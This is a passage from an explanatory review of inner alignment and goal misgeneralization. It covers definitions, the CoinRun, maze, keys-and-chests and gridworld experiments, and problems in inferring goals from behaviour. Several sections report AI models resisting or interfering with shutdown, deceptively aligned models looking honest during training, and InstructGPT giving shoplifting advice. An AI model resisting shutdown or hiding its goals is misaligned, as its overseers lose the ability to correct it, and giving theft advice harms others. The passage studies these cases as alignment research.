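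Hubinger described the paper as a deep dive into one part of the robustness problem and did not claim that the problem was wholly new. Mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective are a special case of systems that keep their capabilities but lose their objective. Those systems are a special case of systems that fail in new situations. He thought the narrower categories posed more concerning safety problems. Another commenter thought the paper's main contribution was to draw attention to the middle category, because people who said they worked on robustness had not been distinguishing failures of capability from failures of objective.

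In a longer reply, Abram Demski, a researcher who had written about different kinds of optimization, distinguished selection from control. Selection includes searching among options, while control means steering the world in some direction. A thermostat controls temperature without searching for anything. A trained system that reliably steers the world in an unintended direction is worrying even if it doesn't search. But Demski thought that defining the problem by control picks out systems by their impact, and that "impactful generalization failures" would give researchers relatively little to work with. A system that searches is easier to recognize as something distinct, although search alone need not be dangerous. He was most interested in systems that both search and control, and expected them to be common among systems that search, because those already have the machinery for complex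 planning.

People who want to drop search therefore have to explain why their cases are worse than the classifier's. Shah's middle case was meant to do this, because a system that competently pursues a goal can do more damage than one that mislabels a picture. But in another discussion of the definition, one commenter said that generalization errors without learned optimizers didn't seem like a huge problem, while powerful optimizers with slightly wrong goals could end the world. On that view, removing search from the definition adds mostly harmless cases.

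### The dispute over "inner alignment"

The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, an online version of the 2019 paper, ties inner alignment to the mesa-objective, but by 2020 many people were using the term for any case where capabilities generalize and the objective does not. Hubinger tried to sort this out with a new set of definitions. He kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and called the wider property objective robustness. He connected the terms by three implications:

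inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

An agent is impact aligned if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. It is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned, even if the agent itself makes mistakes. A base objective is outer aligned if any model that did perfectly on it, given unlimited data, would be intent aligned. An agent has objective robustness if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. It has capability robustness if it still performs well on its behavioural objective in new situations.

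The first implication does not hold in reverse. A network without internal search cannot be inner aligned in Hubinger's sense because it has no mesa-objective to align, but it can still have or lack objective robustness. If it lacks objective robustness and stays competent, it is misaligned in the broad sense but not in the strict one. Hubinger classified deceptive alignment as a failure of inner alignment, assuming that deception requires mesa-optimization. He added that without this assumption it would be a failure of objective robustness.

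The narrower meaning of "mesa-objective" was easy to lose in conversation. On AXRP in 2021, Hubinger described the "actual objective" that a model might end up pursuing, then said this is called the mesa-objective. Barnett argued that a model might pursue something without having a mesa-objective.

Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, two of the researchers who later published the experiment with the yellow line, wrote about the dispute in June 2021. They thought it reflected two approaches to alignment. Under the objective-focused approach, which they associated with Hubinger and the 2019 paper, developers should specify the right goal and then make sure that the model adopts it. Under the generalization-focused approach, which they attributed to Shah, developers should aim for good behaviour on the training data and then for acceptable behaviour everywhere else.

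The two approaches also set different standards for outer alignment. Under Hubinger's definition, the base objective has to be right in every situation a model might meet, while in the generalization-focused approach it only has to encourage the right behaviour in training. Koch and Langosco defended the weaker standard by arguing that the scores an objective would give outside the training data cannot influence the model. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things are equally good by this standard. Hubinger would call the second a bad objective, whereas Shah attributes any difference between the two to how the model generalizes.

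Koch and Langosco saw merit in both approaches. They thought the objective-focused one was useful if models learn to plan flexibly according to internal goals that researchers can understand. The other approach also covers a model that runs on complicated heuristics and generalizes competently in the wrong direction. They used the term "objective robustness" for their own experiments because they expected many readers to take "inner misalignment" as a claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimization for the first time, which they had not done. The following year's paper called the same kind of failure "goal misgeneralization".

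Both camps still used the concept of a goal. Demski asked Shah how he would define acceptable behaviour without some notion of what a system intends. Shah replied that he did not hope to, and was happy for "acceptable" to mean that the system is trying to do what people want. He objected to the idea that this "trying" would take the form of a simple utility function or the output of a particular neuron. Koch was dissatisfied with judging a model's objective purely from behaviour, because a deceptive model would look like an honest one throughout training.

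### Consequences for finding and fixing the goal

The choice of definition affects which remedies researchers look for. Hubinger still hoped that all dangerous models would use internal search, so that researchers could find the part that holds the objective and check it.

Barnett and Shah both worried that a network might have no clean, explicit objective inside it, in which case a tool built to extract one would fail or return something misleading. Shah applied this worry to the prisoner Bob. Bob is dangerous, but Shah did not think a method for finding the mesa-objective in a network's weights would work on a system like him.

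Hubinger was less worried about the switch-case agent, because researchers could read a fixed switch statement to see which objective applies in which situation. He expected the search itself to be the hard part to interpret. He was more concerned about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimization, possibly through many layers. He thought that humans seem to work this way and that AI systems might too. Barnett had a similar worry about nested conditions inside complicated loops. Both expected some systems to be very hard to interpret, but Hubinger's hardest case was a system that does search, so finding search in a network would not guarantee that its goal was easy to find.

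Preventing mesa-optimizers from arising, another remedy in the 2019 paper, would help less if systems without search can also pursue the wrong goal, because developers would still have to check how the remaining heuristics generalize. Preventing search might also leave them with a less capable system, which would matter much more if Hubinger is right that dangerous capabilities need optimization.

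As a compromise, Demski suggested counting something as a mesa-objective if researchers could, given enough time, point to places in the network that represent the network's goal. Changing those places would change the network's apparent objective, much as interfering with the motivation centres of a brain changes what a person seems to want. Koch thought this sounded reasonable. This definition gives interpretability researchers something to look for without requiring the goal to be a single function that everything else in the network serves.

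The generalization-focused approach offers remedies that do not depend on finding a goal. Developers can use adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them. Shah also suggested retraining systems regularly, so that each version only has to behave acceptably for a limited time and has less opportunity to meet unfamiliar situations. He would require acceptable behaviour on inputs reasonably likely to occur, rather than on every possible input. He admitted that this would not give a formal guarantee, but thought the search for a literal guarantee was "pretty doomed anyway".

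Demski found a gap in this approach. A system needs information about how the objective applies outside its training data, and the training scores do not contain it. More data and better inductive biases might help. The objective-focused approach would fill the gap by aligning the mesa-objective, but Shah did not expect networks to have a mesa-objective in the relevant sense. Demski told Koch that both approaches looked "a bit doomed" to him.

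## How goal misgeneralization is defined and demonstrated from behaviour

Barnett, Hubinger and the others had argued mostly about imagined agents. In 2022, two groups published definitions of goal misgeneralization that do not refer to search, along with trained systems that fit them. Langosco and colleagues worked with agents that play simple video games. Shah and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, wanted a definition that applies to any system that learns, and one of their examples is a language model.

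### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues first describe a misgeneralizing agent informally, as one that "appears to optimize" a different reward. This is hard to make precise, because one could invent an objective that even an agent blundering into walls maximizes, just as one could for a bottle cap. So they needed a test of whether a goal helps to explain the agent's behaviour.

They took one from earlier work by Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher who also ran the test for them. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one run. Either an agent with a goal produced the run, or a device did, meaning a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule it might be, so each explanation is a mixture of many candidates:

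p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d)

Here R is a possible reward function and d is a possible device. The weight η is how plausible each candidate is before anyone sees the run, and the other factor is how likely that candidate is to produce the run. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. A device that happens to fit one particular run is one of very many possible devices, so it has little weight. For a given run, p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) if a goal from a fairly short list predicts the run well.

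Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal. They scripted four kinds of behaviour rather than training agents, and started each from random squares. They reported the average results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | Agents | Devices | Published probability of an agent |
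|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Policy knows one route and wanders when it starts elsewhere (incapable) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the new place (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that an agent produced a run is

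p(agent | τ) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d))

where a is the number in the agents column and d the number in the devices column. For the misgeneralizing policy, a − d is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. Since e^(−15.9) is about 0.0000001, the probability is almost exactly 1. For the incapable policy, a − d is 72 − 69 = 3, and 1 / (1 + e³) is about 0.047.

The published probability for the incapable policy is 0.0674, which would need a difference of about 2.6 instead of 3. Rounding is enough to explain this, because if 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anything from 2 to 4, and the probability anything from 0.12 down to 0.02. The wandering policy made up to 50 random choices among four moves. The negative log probability of 50 such choices is 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so the devices explain the wandering about as well as pure chance does.

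The test gives the same result for the misgeneralizing policy and the robust one, because both act as if they had a goal. Only the low reward shows that the misgeneralizing policy has the wrong goal. The devices in this experiment received as input only the kind of square directly ahead of them (empty, wall, start or goal). The result shows that walking to the old goal looks more like pursuing a goal than like a very simple reflex, but a richer set of devices might have matched the behaviour more closely.

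Langosco and colleagues admit that the definition is hard to use in practice. Sensible weights for the possible goals are generally difficult to choose, and the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments. For their video games, they watched what the agents did and proposed a goal that fitted, rather than computing the mixtures.

### Able to do one thing, doing another

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a system from scratch. Tuning could mean a better prompt or a little extra training. They call the system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended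 task but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one.

Shah and colleagues draw on the intentional stance for their definition, which they state "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". More than one goal may be consistent with the same behaviour, and the set of consistent goals can change from one setting to the next.

Taken literally, the last condition is easy to meet, because even a robot that only stands still meets it by being good at standing still. For their examples, Shah and colleagues therefore also ask for a "non-trivial task" on which the system scores close to the best possible. They do not define "non-trivial", and they call their account of capability provisional. These gaps matter less for a game-playing agent than for an unfamiliar system, because most people would agree on what counts as a skill in a game.

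The capability condition makes Shah and colleagues' definition stricter than Langosco's in one respect. If a maze agent heads efficiently for a corner but could not have found the cheese even after some tuning, Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure, while Langosco's definition could still count it as goal misgeneralization.

The definition is much wider in another respect, since it also applies outside reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. For example, an assistant might learn to book flights from two past choices by its user, Alice. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. But weights of −5, +2 and +1 predict the same two choices. An assistant that learns these weights will seek out expensive night flights, and in the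 test it books the flight that Alice would like least. This assistant does perform a small search, since it scores every flight by an explicit objective and picks the highest, but the definition would apply even if it did not.

Shah and colleagues' definition also covers image classifiers. Other researchers had found that a program for spotting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and one can interpret the program as having the goal of detecting rulers. A reader had raised a similar case in 2020 to ask what was new about inner misalignment. Langosco and colleagues think it is difficult to separate capabilities from goals in a classifier, so they limit their definition to reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to the reward.

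Neither definition specifies how bad the outcome has to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco's group defined goal-directedness formally but not "low reward", and that Shah's group set no reference value either. Marklund and colleagues propose calling an agent's results harmful if they are worse than what would have happened had nobody deployed it. By this standard, an agent that runs past a coin has done no harm. Harm can also be minor, as when a robot knocks over a vase, so to measure how catastrophic a result is, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

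According to both 2022 papers, goal misgeneralization does not require mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct because a mesa-optimizer might have the correct objective but pursue it by undesirable means. They concede that the difference might disappear under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization and say that goal misgeneralization can also occur without explicit search.

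These statements follow from the definitions. In the grid test, a route planner and a table listing the right move for every square would produce the same runs and therefore the same probabilities. But neither group checked whether its trained agents searched, so the experiments do not show that goal misgeneralization has happened without search.

### The coin, the mazes and the keys

The best-known experiment uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses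 this as its example of goal misgeneralization.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were far more likely to pursue it, and more randomization increased that likelihood further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level touched it slightly more often than this estimate, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. But training with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make them look for it everywhere.

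Langosco and colleagues describe what the agents were doing as "move right", and they acknowledge that other descriptions might fit. They also found that the part of the agent that picks actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different goals.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports two experiments in mazes. In one, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese, and during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This was somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward.

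In the other maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, and was then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek diagonal lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects.

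The last game is the one with keys and chests that Barnett suggested in 2019. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth picking up. In the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, which made half of the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the pictures of its own keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

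This experiment shows more clearly than the others how loose the description of a goal can be. Langosco and colleagues describe the objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which fits most runs. But an agent that chases its own inventory display is reacting to the look of a key, and is no longer acting very competently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar attraction in a language model agent, which used keys correctly to open doors but was also drawn to a key that had no use.

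### Monsters, trees and a bad guide

In the games so far, the researchers caused the distribution shift by changing the environment. Shah and colleagues used Monster Gridworld to show that an agent can also cause one by its own actions. The game is a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each encounter with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the shield and the monster are both destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

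Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on runs of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let them play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. They did not ignore apples altogether, so their goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended one. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The short runs did provide some evidence of the intended goal, because the agents earned points for apples and never for shields, but agents that preferred shields still scored well.

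In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously as it acts, so there is no separate test. It earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With the paper's settings, the probability that a new tree appears is about 29% when nine of the ten trees are left, 9% when one is left, and one in a million when there are none. The agent should therefore chop slowly when trees are scarce.

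At first the agent chopped so poorly that chopping faster always increased its reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had also learned to chop too much, and in most copies of the environment it cut down every tree. It then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, so the trees never grew back once they were all gone.

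The version with zero regrowth shows that a system can do permanent damage by pursuing a goal that had worked well until then, and that more training afterwards does not undo the damage. This holds even if one calls the behaviour an ordinary mistake by an agent that had not finished learning, because the agent could correct the mistake only when the environment allowed it to.

Shah and colleagues' running example is an agent that other researchers at DeepMind had trained to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order it did not know at the start. The agent lost points for visiting a wrong sphere. During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, although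 it could observe its score falling, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random.

When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is a capability failure, and it would have lowered the score much less, since an agent that does nothing or acts randomly usually scores 0 or 1. Of the game experiments in the two papers, following the bot is the clearest case of a competent agent doing worse than one that takes no action. The training partly explains why the agent followed the bot. It got no reward for doing so, but it had a secondary task of predicting where the bot was.

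Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. The model handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after it had been told the value of 6.

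The ten dialogues take the place of training data here, and Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That satisfies the definition, but "goal" seems too strong a word, because a rule that a question always comes before an answer would predict the same replies. The same problem arose with Barnett's lander, and a definition based only on behaviour cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

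A final case might not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It could have learned to be informative regardless of harm, because most of its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the model was doing what training rewarded, and the fault was in the reward. Outsiders often cannot see enough of a commercial system's training to tell which explanation is correct.

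### Which goals agents learn

Researchers designed most of these systems to show goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues say they did so deliberately in many of their examples, which therefore provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice. Langosco and colleagues likewise modified their games so that a proxy matched the reward during training but not afterwards. The experiments show that goal misgeneralization is possible in trained networks. To estimate how often it occurs, Shah and colleagues suggest changing features that stayed constant during training and counting how many of them cause the problem.

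Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization under two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over to new situations, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls such a situation goal-environment ambiguity. Both conditions are common, but neither guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect it to do so when the proxy uses simpler features or provides feedback more often, as keys do compared with chests. Later researchers tested in more detail what agents learn, but still used small mazes.

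Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the yellow gem result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. In the original, the game shrank the picture before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The simpler version removed this flaw, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line.

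The explanation is that the agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it with either. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot use it to find a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both objects and tends to prefer the line. Which grid an agent used could depend only on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the choice of grid explained much but not all of the agents' preferences. Among 512 agents trained with different seeds to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

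So "pursues yellow things" described the original agent reasonably well but would have given wrong predictions about others trained in the same way. An observer could discover this only by testing colours the first experiment did not include.

The 2% figure from CoinRun is also specific to that game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three mazes, varying the share of levels in which the proxy conflicted with the intended goal. In two of the mazes, one with cheese that was usually in a corner and the other a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

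Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method in which an automatic opponent picks levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the opponent picks more of those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method gives a policy that scores within a small margin ε of the best possible on any mixture of the game's levels.

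In experiments, the strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 showed the conflict, but it used exact knowledge of the best possible scores. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The method also assumes that developers can produce levels where the goals conflict and that the reward is correct in those levels, and these assumptions are hard to meet outside a maze.

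Brown and Young (2026) report the most systematic study in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, and the rest learned one and then another. Each agent then had to choose between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24.

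The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the remaining quarter. Excluding near ties, they identified the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time, in a cross-validation that also included agents trained with distracting objects. Footnote 7 of the 2019 paper assumes that search would give a system a coherent objective. These agents' preferences were largely coherent in unfamiliar situations, although nobody had built in a search or shown that training had produced one. This is a very modest kind of coherence, however, because the agents were only choosing which of two objects to walk to.

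Shape influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem result had suggested. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, the weakest. Old goals also persisted. An agent trained to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still had a preference for blue objects and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened the preference for that feature and produced a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

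Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a fixed level. Suppose that this level is 1, all features start at 0 and all learn at the same speed:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
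| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Once the agent has trained on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training on the red cross then adds the remaining 0.5, half of which goes to red and half to the cross shape. The order of training therefore affects which shape the agent ends up preferring. In the full model, features are learned at different speeds and can affect one another.

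With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including those trained with distracting objects, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. Accuracy was 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.10% for a version that used both stages but not their order, so the order made little difference overall.

This is progress on predicting which goal an agent will learn, at least for one type of network in one type of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the large number of similar training sequences partly makes up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing the seed alone could reverse a preference.

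## Whether behaviour is enough to show that a system has the wrong goal

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. observed trained systems skilfully doing something unwanted, and named a goal that fitted the behaviour. Treating such behaviour as proof of inner misalignment requires inferring that the system has a goal from the fact that the goal fits. This is a large step, because a great many goals fit any behaviour.

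### Goals that fit anything

Any agent is perfect by the standard of a reward invented for doing whatever it does, just as the bottle cap was. If such a reward counts as the agent's goal, no system can ever fail at its own goal. Capability misgeneralization disappears, because every mistake counts as competent pursuit of some goal, and inner misalignment in the broad sense means only that a system did something unwanted.

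Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Shah and colleagues' flight-booking assistant learned to give price a weight of 1, and they note that its choices also fit a weight of 0.999. They reasonably call such alternatives irrelevant, since both weights lead to the same booking in their test.

Shah and colleagues also discuss a program that other researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf appeared with snow. The program then answered "wolf" whenever it saw snow. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a skilled program with the goal of detecting snow. One could equally call it a program that tries to detect wolves and is bad at it, since both descriptions predict the same answers to the same photographs.

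### A maximizer and a minimizer that act alike

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each action is, and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer p and R from it.

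Imagine an agent with two levers, which always pulls the left one. Let R be 1 for left and 0 for right. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer of R | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Perfect minimizer of −R | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Pulls left whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Left |

The maximizer is good at achieving its goal, while the minimizer has the opposite goal and is as bad as possible at achieving it. More observation will not distinguish them, because they will also make the same choice with every other set of levers. This ambiguity is worse than the one in the maze with red doors, which a single maze with blue doors could resolve.

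Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest description does not solve this problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The maximizer and the minimizer are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. Some of the simplest descriptions are also implausible, such as a planner that ignores rewards and does whatever the person does. A believable account of a person is longer, because it has to specify their biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot get these from observation alone. People often agree about what others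 want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans and how to find out what would be good for them. Someone who only wants to predict a trained agent may not care which description is true, as long as the agent stays the same. The difference matters once the agent's abilities change. If further training replaced a bad planner with a good one, an agent with reward R would keep pulling the left lever, while an agent with reward −R would switch to the right. This is relevant to misaligned AI because the worry is mostly about systems more capable than the ones researchers have tested.

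Still, the assumption needed here is mild. An agent that dodges obstacles in thousands of unfamiliar levels is probably good at achieving some goal, rather than trying to achieve the opposite and failing every time. This doesn't establish which goal it has, but further experiments can help identify it.

### The wall in CoinRun

In the CoinRun training levels, the coin always lay by the end wall, so an agent would have earned the full reward whether its goal was to reach the coin, reach the wall or move right. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it. This is evidence against the coin being their goal, but their behaviour fits the other two goals equally well.

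Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. An agent drawn to the wall should stay there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. If the runs were independent and the agent had more than about a 2.6% chance of stopping in each, it would have gone through all 114 times with a probability of less than one in twenty.

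The agent also estimated how much reward was still to come, and its behaviour did not match these estimates. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that makes the estimates, which training uses to improve the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent carried on through it. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor had learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

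This is good evidence that the agent was not trying to stay at the wall. It also rules out using the critic's estimate to predict what the agent would do next. A researcher who had looked inside the agent and taken the critic's estimate as its goal would have made the wrong prediction all 114 times.

The experiment leaves several other possibilities open. Training levels ended when the agent got the coin, so it never had to learn what to do afterwards. If its goal was only to touch the wall, it had already succeeded when it went through the wall. Its goal might also have been something it had always found at the end of a level and expected to find further on. Or "move right" might be only a habit of heading right while avoiding obstacles, rather than a goal. A level in which the only route to the right began with a long detour to the left would help distinguish a goal from a habit, since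 an agent with a goal should take the detour and an agent with a habit should get stuck.

### Narrowing the choice

Researchers have three main ways to choose between goals that fit the same behaviour. One is to prefer a goal that explains a lot of behaviour with few assumptions, as in the comparison of agents with devices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a related measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For each average score an agent could get on a candidate goal, they find the policy that gets this score while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. They then check how well the most predictive of these policies predicts the agent's actions. The measure is meant to capture how unlikely the agent was to get its score by accident.

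With the two levers, each policy pulls left with some fixed probability. A probability of 0 perfectly predicts an agent that always pulls right, just as a probability of 1 perfectly predicts one that always pulls left. The basic measure therefore gives the highest possible score for pursuing R to an agent that never gets any R. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the measure negative for any agent that does worse than chance could fix this. This is a sensible normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

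A reward for doing whatever the agent does would fit its behaviour perfectly, so someone has to decide which goals are candidates. In CoinRun, "move right" is a much shorter explanation than a list of every move in every level. But a habit of moving right is as short an explanation as a goal of moving right, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one.

Another way to check whether a system has a skill is to change it slightly, with the better prompt or brief extra training that Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows. If a maze agent that ignores cheese starts finding it after brief retraining, it probably already had the skill. In the flight-booking example, they suppose that quick tuning means changing the assistant's three weights. The assistant is then capable of picking the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because nothing in it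 represents daytime legs. With a neural network, it is much harder to tell whether the skill was already there, since extra training can also teach a new one.

With language models, researchers can change the instructions instead. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, in which models interfered with a shutdown command as if they wanted to survive. In Google DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. It went straight ahead and asked in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply, and to 100% when they also made clear that complying mattered more than the maths. It stayed at 100% when the model was told that a newer model would replace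 it. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions should have resisted most when it was going to be replaced.

The experiment suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its task, though Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter objected that the model may have worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, which is the kind of reasoning that worries people, and then given more weight to an explicit order. Its obedience does not show that the reasoning was absent. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and the results again depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and even on where in the prompt it appeared. Behaviour that is this sensitive to the prompt is weak evidence that a model has a fixed goal.

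### Goals as predictions

The remaining way is to treat a goal attribution as a prediction. If we say the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right, we are predicting what it will do when the level changes again, and further tests can prove us wrong. This makes goal attribution an ordinary scientific hypothesis. It also largely solves the triviality problem, because a goal invented afterwards to fit whatever happened predicts nothing.

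However, such forecasts have limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied an ideal agent whose goal is known, which always picks the action it believes is best, and which correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people observe it. Even so, its behaviour there may not determine what it will do elsewhere.

One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatment A, which works for 40% of patients, and treatment B, which works for 60%. The question is what the AI would choose for patients who also take a drug that raises their blood pressure to a fixed level. Without the drug, 40% of patients are already at that level, and B works for all of them and A for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, so the AI could expect B to work for anywhere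 between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug, and A for between 20% and 80%.

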